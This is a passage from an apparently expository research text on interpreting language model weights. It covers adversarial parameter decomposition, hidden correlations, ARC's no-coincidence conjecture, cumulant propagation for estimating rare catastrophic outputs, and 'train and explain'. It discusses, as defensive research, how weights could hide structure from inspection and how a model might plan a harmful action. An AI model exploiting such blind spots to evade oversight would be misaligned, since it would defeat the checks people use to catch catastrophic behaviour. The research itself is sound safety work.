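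*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Suppose someone invents a separate part for every input. Each part produces the right output for its input but has nothing to do with how the network works. For any given input, deleting all the other parts would give perfect results, but leaving some of them partly active would reveal that the parts don't describe the network.

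Braun and colleagues' method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also uses random strengths, but it adds a search for the most harmful ones. The search can change only the parts that the method has classified as unimportant. The SPD experiments used toy networks, whereas Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were in use. The model needed an average of 205 parts at each position in a text.

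The parts don't add up exactly to the original matrices, so there is also a residual in the strict sense. Leaving it out raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.72, a level the model had already reached after 82% of its training. Giving the unimportant parts random strengths gave a loss of 2.84, which the model had reached after 27% of its training.

The worst combinations did much more damage. Braun and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320 steps. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so the combinations found after 320 steps made the model confidently wrong.

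Random removal can be misleading. In one example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Braun and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that could produce this prediction. They found a set of six, but needed 150 when they required the set to withstand random or worst-case strengths.

| Parts kept at full strength | Other parts deleted | Other parts at random strengths | Other parts at the worst strengths |
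|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | less than 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The rise in probability from the original 0.586 to 0.969 should already have been a warning that the rest of the model isn't just harmless noise. The six parts promote "her", but the small set leaves out other parts that favor different words. Someone who checked the six parts only with random strengths might miss this. A replacement test should therefore check whether the behavior stays the same, not just whether the model still gets the right answer.

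The effect of removing some parts of a model can also depend on which other parts are missing. In another example, the model has to close an angle bracket and gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing a few parts of an early attention layer from the full model lowers this to 0.015. Removing the same few parts after deleting everything outside a set of 158 parts gives a probability of about 1.000. If the parts outside the set are kept at their worst strengths instead of deleted, the probability drops to about 0.02.

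A network can fail the worst-case test even if its unimportant parts are independent. Suppose 10,000 unimportant parts each raise or lower the output by 0.01, with independent random signs. Deleting all of them typically changes the output by about 1, and removing a random fraction of each changes it by about 0.6. But an adversary who deletes only the parts that raise the output changes it by about 50. This change is much larger because the adversary chooses what to delete after seeing the signs, as with adversarial examples.

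Braun and colleagues note that an adversary can exploit random interference in unused parts of a network, so demanding complete robustness could rule out good explanations. They don't have a fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which removals people are likely to make in practice when they study or edit a model, and requiring the explanation to survive those.

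## Could training leave correlations that the finished weights do not reveal?

Finished weights can contain correlations that nobody could realistically find by inspecting them. Whether gradient descent produces such correlations is unsettled.

### Patterns that no fast test finds

Every network's starting weights depend on each other in a hidden way. A program generates these "random" weights by a fixed rule from a seed, a number often only 64 bits long. The seed completely determines even a billion weights, yet a good generator's output passes practically any test that doesn't try out the possible seeds. This dependence is harmless because the rule has nothing to do with the data or the task.

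The standard example of a hidden pattern in computer science is the planted clique. The example starts with a million points and a fair coin flip for each pair to decide whether a line joins them. A clique is a group of points with a line between every pair, and the largest one that arises by chance has about 33 points. A larger clique is then planted by picking 100 points at random and drawing all the missing lines between them. The probability of a clique that large arising by chance is about 2^−3,500.

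The planted clique barely changes any simple statistic. It adds about 2,500 lines to a total of 250 billion, but that total varies by about 350,000 by chance. Each of the 100 points gains about 50 lines, but the number of lines at a point varies by about 500 by chance. The clique isn't visible in the spectrum either. If we write +1 for a line and −1 for a missing one, the clique is a rank-one pattern with a strength of 100, and it would need a strength of about 1,000 to produce an eigenvalue outside the bulk.

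Known fast methods work only if the clique has at least about 1,000 points, the square root of the total number. Computer scientists widely believe that no fast method can find much smaller cliques, but they haven't proved it.

But anyone who has the list of 100 points can confirm the clique by checking 4,950 pairs. Although the list is very hard to find, it is an excellent explanation in surprise accounting, because it takes about 1,470 bits to state and accounts for 4,950 coin flips.

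A weight matrix could contain a similar pattern, with positive weights in place of lines. The pattern would have little effect on most inputs, because each neuron adds up a million terms. But if an input activated only the 100 chosen neurons, the matching neurons in the next layer would receive a total about ten times as large as independent signs would give.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a different case, in which someone tries many random networks and keeps the most extreme one, which is unusual but contains no pattern. Suppose each network reads 20 true-or-false inputs and its outputs look like fair coin flips between +1 and −1. Its average output over all 1,048,576 possible inputs is then typically about 0.001 away from zero. The highest average among a million such networks would be about 0.005, nearly five standard deviations above zero. This high average is due only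 to the search, and nothing in the selected network's weights explains it. Someone who watched the search could report that the network was unlucky but could not give a short explanation that others could check.

Choosing one network from a million random ones can make any outcome at most a million times as likely, regardless of how the choice is made. If a catastrophe had a probability of 10^−18 in a random network, it would have a probability of at most 10^−12 in the chosen one.

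Cryptographic results imply that, in the worst case, a network can contain structure that no efficient inspection of its weights would reveal. They don't show whether SGD produces such structure when nobody is trying to hide anything.

### Is gradient descent a strong enough search?

The argument against SGD producing such correlations is that it searches locally. Each step slightly changes the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on the current batch, so SGD tends to build a pattern only if the first small pieces already lower the loss. If a pattern helps only once it is complete, the gradient gives almost no signal to start building it. Even sparse parity, which has a faint early signal, takes many steps to learn.

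SGD is much stronger where the gradient does give a signal. In the wide network where only the last layer is trained, a few steps fit 100 targets that random search would need about 2^1,110 draws to hit. The limit on choosing from a million networks therefore doesn't apply to a million SGD steps.

SGD can also create patterns that are easy to see during training but hard to detect in the finished weights. Each update comes from particular activations and error signals, which an observer could record at the time. By the end of training, the same update may lie below the detection threshold.

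### How much of the weights does training determine?

Training can't put more information into a network than the data contains. For example, if a classifier learns from 50,000 images with ten possible labels, the labels contain at most 166,000 bits. For a given set of images, starting weights and batch order, they can therefore lead to at most 2^166,000 different final networks. If the network has 137,000 weights, the labels supply at most about 1.2 bits per weight.

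This limit is too loose to help with language models. Suppose a model with a billion weights trains on 20 billion tokens, each with 3 bits that the model couldn't predict. That comes to 60 bits per weight, more than the 16 bits that computers often use to store one. The number of steps isn't much of a limit either, because each token contributes its own gradient direction. There could be 20 times as many directions as weights, although real gradients overlap heavily.

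Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and found that they could store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter (most parameters are weights) after seeing each fact about 1,000 times. This held even when each parameter was stored in only 8 bits. John Morris and co-authors (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random strings, which a model can only memorize. These models stored about 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and about 3.8 bits with 32-bit parameters.

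On these figures, the memorized data accounts for an eighth to a quarter of the space the parameters take up. The rest isn't necessarily random. If a network kept two copies of every weight, it would store half as many bits per weight, but each weight would be perfectly correlated with its copy. The measurements also count only what the researchers could recover from the model's predictions. The weights may hold other traces of the training data that have no effect on those predictions.

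A tiny share of the information in the weights can control behavior. The rank-one change to the 4096-by-4096 matrix takes about 0.0005 bits per weight to specify, but on the training input it affects the output as much as all the starting weights together.

Counting bits therefore can't rule out harmful correlations, so the presumption of independence needs some other support. A billion parameters with 3.6 bits each could hold 3.6 billion bits of selection. If we apply the same limit as for the random search, training could make an outcome up to 2^3,600,000,000 times as likely.

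### The no-coincidence principle

Gowers (2023), in *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?*, argues that if a surprising mathematical statement is true, it is true for a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* calls this the no-coincidence principle. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of pi instead of 10%, there should be an explanation that would make us say "Oh, I get it now."

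The explanation doesn't have to be a proof. In one sense, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. Freeman Dyson gave another example on Edge. He believed that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five, and that nobody can prove this. The digits of large powers of two look random, and if they are, the chance of a match among 100-digit numbers is about 5 in 10^100.

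The main evidence for the principle is that mathematicians usually find reasons for striking coincidences. ARC applies the same idea to neural networks, arguing that if a network's behavior is many standard deviations from an estimate that works for random networks, some structure must be responsible. ARC also thinks an explanation no larger than the network should be enough, because it would be another outrageous coincidence if an object had far more independent structure than its size.

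Doron Zeilberger's *Opinion 90* calls the belief that every coincidence has a reason unproved and unprovable. A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* objects more specifically that most mathematical truths are arbitrary. If we pick a complicated program and it runs forever, there may be no further explanation. Mathematicians may find reasons so often because they study unusually well-behaved cases. Gowers himself limits the principle to sufficiently natural statements, and a statement about a billion particular weights hardly seems natural.

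ARC's Jacob Hilton replies that we can count bits instead of judging what is natural. Picking out one of 1,024 possibilities takes 10 bits. If each possibility has a 1% chance of having some property, about 10 of them should have it by chance, and those cases need no further explanation. The principle applies only when a coincidence is much less likely than the amount of selection can explain.

This reply deals with the most extreme of a million random networks. Choosing it took about 20 bits of selection, and its high average is about a one-in-a-million event, so the principle requires no further reason. But the reply also weakens the principle for trained networks. If training supplies billions of bits of selection, the principle allows many harmful correlations with no reason beyond the fact that training selected them. ARC accepts this for the extreme network and would let the explanation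 state only that the search chose it. An estimator that had to verify such a claim could take longer by a factor equal to the number of bits in the weights, and ARC doubts that this would be feasible.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

To make the principle precise enough to test, ARC used reversible circuits, which are logic circuits that never give the same output for two different inputs. Suppose such a circuit takes a string of 60 zeros and ones and outputs another string of the same length. It would be a coincidence if no input ending in 20 zeros gave an output ending in 20 zeros.

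There are 2^40 inputs that end in 20 zeros, about a trillion. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has a 2^−20 chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros. We would expect about a million such inputs, and the probability of there being none is about e^(−1,048,576), or 2^(−1.5 million). At this size, the random circuits ARC suggests would have 400 layers of 20 gates, and there are fewer than 2^232,000 such circuits. Chance alone therefore shouldn't produce even one circuit with no such inputs.

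Some circuits do have the property, of course. If a circuit flips every input, all the zeros at the end become ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that a short piece of advice can point out. More exactly, there is a checking program that reads a circuit and a string of advice such that:

- for every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept;
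- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The program's running time and the length of the advice may grow only as fast as some fixed power of the circuit's size.

The program can accept a circuit without proving anything about it. Suppose a circuit leaves its first 20 inputs unchanged and scrambles the other 40 at random. If the last 20 inputs are zeros, only the middle 20 affect whether the last 20 outputs are also zeros. Those 20 inputs have about a million settings, each with about a one-in-a-million chance of producing those zeros, so about 37% of these circuits have the property by luck. The program can accept every circuit of this kind, since very few random circuits leave a third of their inputs unchanged.

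This tolerance makes the conjecture more plausible. If the program had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think this is false. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

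The conjecture has a little direct evidence. ARC's Eric Neyman reports that small circuits chosen at random from those with the property had very obvious structure, though larger circuits may not. ARC had earlier proved a similar statement about graphs with far more triangles than expected, but concluded that the setting was too simple to be interesting.

The strongest objection is that a circuit could have the property for an intricate reason and still look random to every fast checking program, even one given the best advice. Having the property means that something never happens in an enormous number of cases, and there is no general reason to expect short evidence for that. Nobody has shown that such circuits exist, but ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. *refuting NCP*, a set of informal notes, tentatively suggests that the principle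 holds for many compressible systems but not in general.

Even if the conjecture is true, it only guarantees that advice exists, not that anyone can find it. The planted clique is an example of something that exists but is hard to find. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher giving a personal view admits that the team doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem about using structure to improve its estimates.

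### Wide random networks as a baseline

We can only call a network's behavior a coincidence if we know what random networks do. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when a wide, deep random network gives nearly independent outputs on different inputs. If two inputs have a correlation of k at one layer, their correlation at the next is

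k_next = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²]

where σ is the function each neuron applies, z is a standard Gaussian, and z₁ and z₂ are two of them with correlation k. The formula assumes that the weights are scaled to keep the size of the activations constant and that there are no biases.

If k = 0, the numerator is the square of the average of σ(z), so the correlation stays at zero only if that average is zero. ReLU's average is above zero because ReLU is never negative. Ten ReLU layers raise the correlation between two inputs from 0.5 to about 0.90. If we subtract a constant from the ReLU so that its average is zero, the correlation instead falls to about 0.05.

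In an ordinary deep ReLU network, the outputs on different inputs are strongly correlated even before training. In this case, the cause of the correlation is known and easy to include in an estimate.

Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of the conjecture for random networks with n inputs, each +1 or −1, and n outputs. The networks use tanh, a smooth function whose average is zero. The coincidence is that no input makes all the outputs negative. They don't take a position on whether this version is true.

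As stated, this version seems to be false for an uninteresting reason. Any one input makes all n outputs negative with probability 2^−n, and there are 2^n inputs, so a random network has about one such input on average. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have none. The checking program must accept all of those networks, so it can't reject 99% of random networks. Looking at only half the outputs would probably fix this, because the expected number of such inputs would rise to 2^(n/2) and a network with none would again be extremely rare.

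A more basic limitation of the baseline is that small dependencies between outputs remain at realistic widths. Dunbar and Aaronson say that making these dependencies exponentially small may require exponentially wide networks. For an event as rare as the one in ARC's circuits, even a slight dependence could change the estimated probability by an enormous factor.

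## What does correlated noise do to a heuristic explanation?

Correlated noise can make a heuristic explanation wrong about rare events by a factor of millions, even when it predicts average behavior accurately. Adding the missing correlations fixes the explanation, but nobody has a general way to find them in a trained network.

Suppose the leftover weights add 10,000 terms to a neuron's total, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If the terms are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 100. A sum above 600 is then six standard deviations out, which happens about once in a billion inputs. Now suppose every pair of terms has a correlation of 0.001. The variance of the sum becomes

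10,000 + 10,000 × 9,999 × 0.001 = 109,990

so the standard deviation is about 332, or 3.3 times the independent estimate. A sum above 600 is now only 1.8 standard deviations out. If the sum follows a bell curve, this happens on about 3.5% of inputs, 36 million times as often as the independent estimate.

The average of the sum is 0 in both cases. If the explained part of the neuron contributes 2,000, the neuron's average activation after the ReLU is also practically the same:

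| Quantity | Independent terms | Correlation of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Standard deviation of the leftover | 100 | 332 |
| Chance that the leftover exceeds 600 | 1 in a billion | 3.5% |
| Chance that the neuron switches off | 3 × 10^−89 | 8 × 10^−10 |

Correlation in the noise has little effect on the average activation here only because the explained part of the input is large. If the explained part were zero, the average activation would be about 40 with independent noise terms and 132 with correlated ones, because the average output of a ReLU would then depend on how widely its input varies.

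Estimating the correlation of a single pair this accurately would take more than a million inputs, but a few dozen would show that the spread of the sum is well above 100. The correction to the explanation can also be short. Suppose the terms are correlated because each contains 0.032 times the same random number. Once the explanation includes that shared number, we can treat the rest of each term as independent and get the right standard deviation without listing all 50 million pairs.

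The covariance is enough only if the sum follows a bell curve. Suppose the terms are independent on 999 inputs out of 1,000 and all rise by 1 on the remaining input. The correlation between any two terms is still about 0.001, so the standard deviation of the sum is still about 332. If the sum followed a bell curve with this standard deviation, it would exceed 5,000 with a probability of about 10^−51, but the true probability is one in 1,000.

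The difference is in the higher cumulants. The third cumulant of three terms is the average product of their deviations from their means. Here it is only about 0.001 for any three terms, but the third cumulant of a sum of 10,000 terms adds up a trillion of these values (counting every order).

### One layer of cumulant propagation

Cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed in 2022, starts with the cumulants of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes them, up to some maximum order K. It does this without running the network on any input. With K = 2, it tracks means and covariances.

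For example, take two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Neuron A receives x₁, and neuron B receives 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. A neuron in the next layer receives A's activation minus B's. We want to find this neuron's average activation.

1. **Multiply by the weights.** If the incoming means are μ and the covariance matrix is C, the new ones are Wμ and WCWᵀ. The totals for A and B have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.6. This step is exact.
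2. **Apply the ReLU.** Each activation has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. For variances of 1 and a covariance of c, the covariance of the activations is c/4 + c²/(4π) + smaller terms, which is about 0.180.
3. **Multiply by the next weights.** A − B has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180, or about 0.322.
4. **Apply the ReLU again.** If A − B followed a bell curve, the average activation would be 0.399 × √0.322, or about 0.227.

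The example is small enough to calculate the exact answer:

| What the estimate includes | Average activation |
|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.329 |
| Covariances as well | 0.227 |
| The fourth cumulant of A − B as well | 0.206 |
| Exact answer | 0.178 |

Including the covariance removes about two thirds of the error. Most of the remaining error comes from A − B not following a bell curve, since A − B is exactly zero whenever both neurons are off, which happens on 35% of inputs. Neurons in a wide random layer add up many more terms, so their totals are usually much closer to a bell curve.

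Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, turned this idea into an algorithm for ordinary fully connected networks (MLPs) and worked out its errors. They found that the first term of the series in step 2 is a good approximation for the covariance between two neurons, but not for the variance of a single neuron. In a random layer of width n, the covariance between two neurons is typically about 1/√n, so at n = 256 the second term is only about 2% of the first. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, so keeping only the first term would put the variance of each activation at 0.25 instead of 0.341 at any width.

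Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the single-neuron terms separately. For odd K, they also track a sum of certain cumulants of the next order, which for K = 1 is the total variance of the layer. When they removed both corrections, the error stopped falling with width.

### Results for random networks

Wu and colleagues proved that for wide random networks of a fixed depth, cumulant propagation can estimate the average output faster than sampling. To get a squared error of about ε², sampling must run the network on about 1/ε² inputs. Each run takes about n² operations in a network of width n, so the total is about n²/ε². Their best algorithm needs about n/ε² operations, which is n times fewer.

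The speedup comes from storing the higher cumulants in compressed form. Without this compression, the theorem guarantees only that the method matches sampling. The speedup also requires a squared error of 1/n² or less, up to a constant factor. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which exclude the ReLU, although Wu and colleagues think they could extend it. The error guarantee is an average over random draws of the weights, so it does not apply to any particular network.

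The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested the method on ReLU networks with a width of 256, using about 17 billion sample inputs per network to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four, they were roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient, across computing budgets that differed by a factor of 10 million. Sampling with evenly spread inputs improved efficiency by only a factor of 1 to 10. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC says its unoptimized code often takes longer to run than sampling.

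The rare-event test is closer to the failure described above. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's total exceeds 3 in networks with four hidden layers. They compared their method, cumulant propagation, at K = 3 with sampling 5,695 inputs, which took a similar amount of computation. Once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,695, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, about two in a million. It beat every other method they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

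Good estimates of rare events are therefore possible when the weights really are independent and the estimator tracks the correlations they produce among activations.

### Depth

The activations in a deep network can become strongly non-Gaussian even if every weight is an independent draw. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most proportional to

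(L/n)^K

where L is the number of hidden layers. With K = 3, going from 4 to 32 layers at the same width would raise this limit by a factor of 512. In their tests with eight hidden layers, the best versions fell behind sampling when K reached 4.

In late May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these results. The contest allowed any method, but ARC predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely. In Phase 1, contestants had to estimate the average outputs of random networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. They had enough compute for about 65,000 sample inputs.

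The best methods in Phase 1 of the contest tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organizers made the Phase 2 networks four times as wide and half as deep to give cumulant propagation a better chance. They have not announced final results for either phase, and Phase 2 submissions close on October 17, 2026.

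Participants have published more detailed results, which the organizers have not verified. *A technique census of Phase 1*, one participant's survey, written with help from a language model, reports that the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from 46 times at 4 layers to 1.3 times at 32. One explanation in the survey is that errors in the estimated means accumulate because each layer passes them on without reducing them. Another contributor found that neurons near the ReLU's threshold tend to cross it together, and that these correlations grow with depth.

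An update to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes an experiment that replaced parts of an estimate with their true values. With the exact means and covariances at every layer, the score (squared error adjusted for computation) was 5.5 × 10^−8. Adding each neuron's exact third and fourth cumulants cut the score to about a seventh of that value. So even with exact covariances, most of the achievable improvement would still have had to come from the higher cumulants.

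The same update describes a method that keeps a compressed version of the fourth cumulants instead of all of them. Its squared error was 48% lower than that of ARC's full fourth-order method, and it used roughly 1/200th of the compute. Its squared error was still about eight times that of a carefully designed form of sampling.

### Why trained networks are harder

Cumulant propagation uses every weight and multiplies matrices exactly, so it doesn't simply ignore correlations among the weights. Without ReLUs, it would calculate the covariance correctly even for the matrix followed by its flipped copy. An explanation that replaced the second matrix with fresh noise would fail badly in that case.

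The algorithm applies the presumption of independence when it drops the cumulants above order K. In a wide random network, these cumulants are usually small, and the next layer's weights have no systematic relation to them. Training can make particular higher cumulants large and also adjust the next layer's weights to use them.

Suppose three activations, X, Y and Z, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the network has learned to compute Z = XY. Every pair is uncorrelated, but the third cumulant of the three is 1, the largest possible. The next neuron computes ReLU(X + Y + Z − 2), so its output is 1 if all three are +1 and 0 otherwise. Its average depends entirely on how Z relates to the other two:

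| Relation | True average | Estimate from means and covariances |
|---|---|---|
| All three independent | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| Z = XY | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Z = −XY | 0 | 0.11 |

Networks that learn sparse parity have to compute products like this. An error of a factor of two per neuron compounds when an event depends on many neurons. If a catastrophe required 20 independent neurons of the second kind to be active at once, its probability would be 2^−40. Someone who assumed that all the activations were independent would estimate 2^−60, about a million times too low.

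Tracking all the third cumulants doesn't scale. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 11 billion groups of three and about 12 trillion groups of four. Contestants ran into this problem with much smaller networks. At a width of 256 and a depth of 16, a fourth-order calculation used up 61.5 gigabytes of memory.

Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small student network of width 8 to copy a random teacher of width 16, by lowering the estimated difference between the two networks' outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary SGD. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the student moved away from its random start. That would fit the worry about higher cumulants, although the networks were also far narrower than those the method is designed for.

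Real inputs are another source of correlation, because text and images don't follow the independent bell curves used in these tests. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC is willing to learn the statistics of the inputs from samples because nature, unlike the network, hasn't been optimized to look good to people. The estimator still has to work out from the network's weights what the network does with those inputs.

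### The matching sampling principle

Unlike all these methods, sampling doesn't rely on the weights or activations being independent. If a correlation makes a sum exceed 600 on 3.5% of inputs, a sample of 1,000 inputs will include about 35 such cases. ARC therefore uses sampling as its standard of comparison.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any network architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture. ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unchecked behavior resembles checked behavior. The wide-network results support the principle for one kind of architecture. ARC says it also has fairly general methods for averages of random products.

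Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, illustrates the rule by asking whether more of the numbers below 2^30 have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and find that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number. Sampling gives an estimated difference of 4% of all the numbers. A mechanistic estimator treats each unchecked number as equally likely to be either, so its estimate of the difference is just the 40 extra even cases in the sample, out of about a billion numbers.

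If the numbers behave like independent coin flips, the true difference is typically about 0.003%, so the mechanistic estimate of almost zero is about 1,000 times as accurate as a typical sampling estimate. But if 52% of the numbers were even cases, the mechanistic estimator would keep predicting about 50% until someone gave it a reason to change. As with correlated noise in a heuristic explanation, ARC expects that such a reason would exist and that someone could give it to the estimator as advice.

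Wu and colleagues also state a version for trained networks. Their conjecture, which they call bold, is that a mechanistic method can match any other way of estimating a network's behavior if it is also given the history of how training selected the weights. For instance, this would mean that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and each program's strategy, without having them play.

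### Describing the weights as a typical draw

ARC's main idea for trained networks is to treat the weights as a draw from a different distribution. A trained network is an extremely unlikely draw from the initialization distribution, so a guarantee for typical draws gives little information about it. But the network may be a typical draw from a more structured distribution. The advice would describe that distribution, and the estimator would presume independence only for the remaining randomness.

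The 4096-by-4096 matrix A and its flipped copy are an ordinary pair under the distribution "draw A at random, then flip it to get the second matrix", although two independent random matrices would essentially never match like this. The entries of A are still independent under this description, and it correctly predicts that the pair will carry its input forward. In the wide network that trains only its last layer, the corresponding description is the initial distribution updated on the training data.

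Wu and colleagues describe a similar approach, which splits the weights into a structured part that training selected and a random part. They borrow the idea from Terence Tao's work on primes and other mathematical objects. Even if we knew the structured distribution, we would still need a way to make estimates with it, which Wu and colleagues list as an open problem for networks with non-independent weights.

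The description also has to include how patterns in the weights relate to the data. In the earlier rank-one example, someone who knew only that the matrix was random noise plus a pattern of +1s and −1s would expect the pattern to shift each neuron by about 1/64 on the training input, when the actual shift is 1.

### Sophistication

One way to separate structure from randomness uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of bits. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list them. Yet there is nothing more to understand about the coin flips than about the zeros.

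Sophistication measures only the structured part of a string. We look for a short program that describes a set containing the string, rather than the string itself. The set has to be small enough that the string looks like a random member of it. The sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest such program. For the coin flips, the set is all strings of a million bits, which a very short program can describe.

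Suppose each entry of A is 16 random bits. Two independent matrices of this size have a complexity of about 537 million bits. A and its flipped copy have about 268 million, since the second matrix adds no information. The sophistication is tiny in both cases, but the second description includes the rule that links the matrices, which an estimator needs. In surprise accounting, stating this rule takes a few bits and saves 268 million.

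Neither measure limits how long the program may run, which makes both hard to use in practice. AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself, had no training data, so a short program containing the rules, the learning method and a random seed would reproduce all its weights. But the program would have to repeat the whole training run, and this would not help us understand what the weights do. Winer suggests that useful advice might consist of a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to run. He calls these ideas "half-baked" and says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

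ARC also doubts that describing the weights is quite the right goal. Suppose a network's first layers apply a one-way function to some of its weights, and its later layers use the result to decide what to do. A one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product. The function's result could have a simple pattern, such as every second number repeating the one before it, even though those weights look completely random.

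Those weights can be described briefly as "random weights for which the function gives this pattern". But nobody could draw weights from this distribution without inverting the function, and an estimator that treated the original weights as independent noise would miss the pattern. ARC suggests that the advice should describe the function's output instead. That requires first knowing which of the many quantities a network computes from its weights has the pattern.

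## Can the correlations be recorded or prevented during training?

An observer may be able to record the correlations as they form during training, but this proposal doesn't yet include a complete method for even a simple trained network. Adding noise during training can limit the correlations' effects but doesn't reliably remove them, because many small correlated terms can add up to more than the noise.

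### Train and explain

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes running a second algorithm alongside training, a scheme it calls "train and explain". The training algorithm T turns a random seed into finished weights. The seed fixes every random choice, including the initial weights and the examples in each batch. The explaining algorithm E gets the same seed, so it can follow every training step and build up the advice as it goes.

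ARC conjectures that every training algorithm T has a matching E such that:

- E takes at most a constant multiple of the time that T takes;
- an estimator that reads the weights and the advice is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation, on average over seeds and over random questions about the network.

The random questions keep E from measuring the answer beforehand and writing it down as the advice, which it could do if the estimator only had to give the network's average output. For a chess network, the question might be how often it wins from a certain position, and E has to finish the advice before anyone picks the position.

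If explaining takes as long as training, the total cost doubles. ARC considers this a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

Cryptography gives a reason to watch training instead of waiting for the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, inspecting them afterward would be hopeless. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center hopes instead to update an estimator's advice during training, so that whenever the model learns a fact, the advice gains the same fact. For example, if the model learned that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, the advice would include the ozone damage, and the estimator could count the model's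 plan to sell the chemical as a catastrophe.

E could still miss important structure even with access to every training step. In the earlier sparse parity example, the noise in each batch's gradient was about 100 times as large as the signal that made the four secret weights drift together. E would have all the data it needed to find this drift, but it would have to do so quickly. ARC says it is unclear whether an explaining process would always have enough time to find a short description of the structure that training produced.

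### Reporting bad luck without proof

Sometimes E can know that a network is unusual but cannot prove it. If T keeps the most extreme of a million random networks, as in the earlier example, E can report that the average output of about 0.005 is unusually high, but it has no pattern to cite as evidence.

Checking the report requires running the network on about 40,000 sample inputs to bring the sampling error down to 0.005, and on about a million, nearly all the possible inputs, to bring it down to 0.001. An estimator with less computing time than that has to accept E's report without checking it.

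ARC accepts this because the conjecture only requires estimates to be accurate on average over training runs, so a skeptic doesn't need to be able to verify the advice. If someone has shown that E works for a type of network, the estimator can rely on E's reports without checking them. But someone has to show that E works first. ARC hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, and an E found that way would still need some guarantee that its reports are reliable.

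### A trained second layer

ARC's most concrete attempt involves a network with n₀ inputs and one very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons. The first-layer weights stay at their random initial values, SGD trains the second layer, and the output passes through a final activation function. This is nearly the network from the earlier last-layer calculation, but the goal here is to estimate its average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve rather than its outputs on particular examples.

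Cumulant propagation can fail here because a trained second layer can combine the hidden neurons so that higher-order cumulants matter more. Suppose SGD has taught the second layer to compute the product of two inputs, so the total entering the final activation is

f(x) = x₁x₂

This total has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a third cumulant of 0, just like a standard bell curve. Its fourth cumulant is 6, whereas a bell curve's is 0. An estimator that stopped at the third cumulant would get the following results:

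| Quantity | Estimate from the first three cumulants | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Average output after a ReLU | 0.399 | 0.318 |
| Chance that f exceeds 6 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 2,700 |

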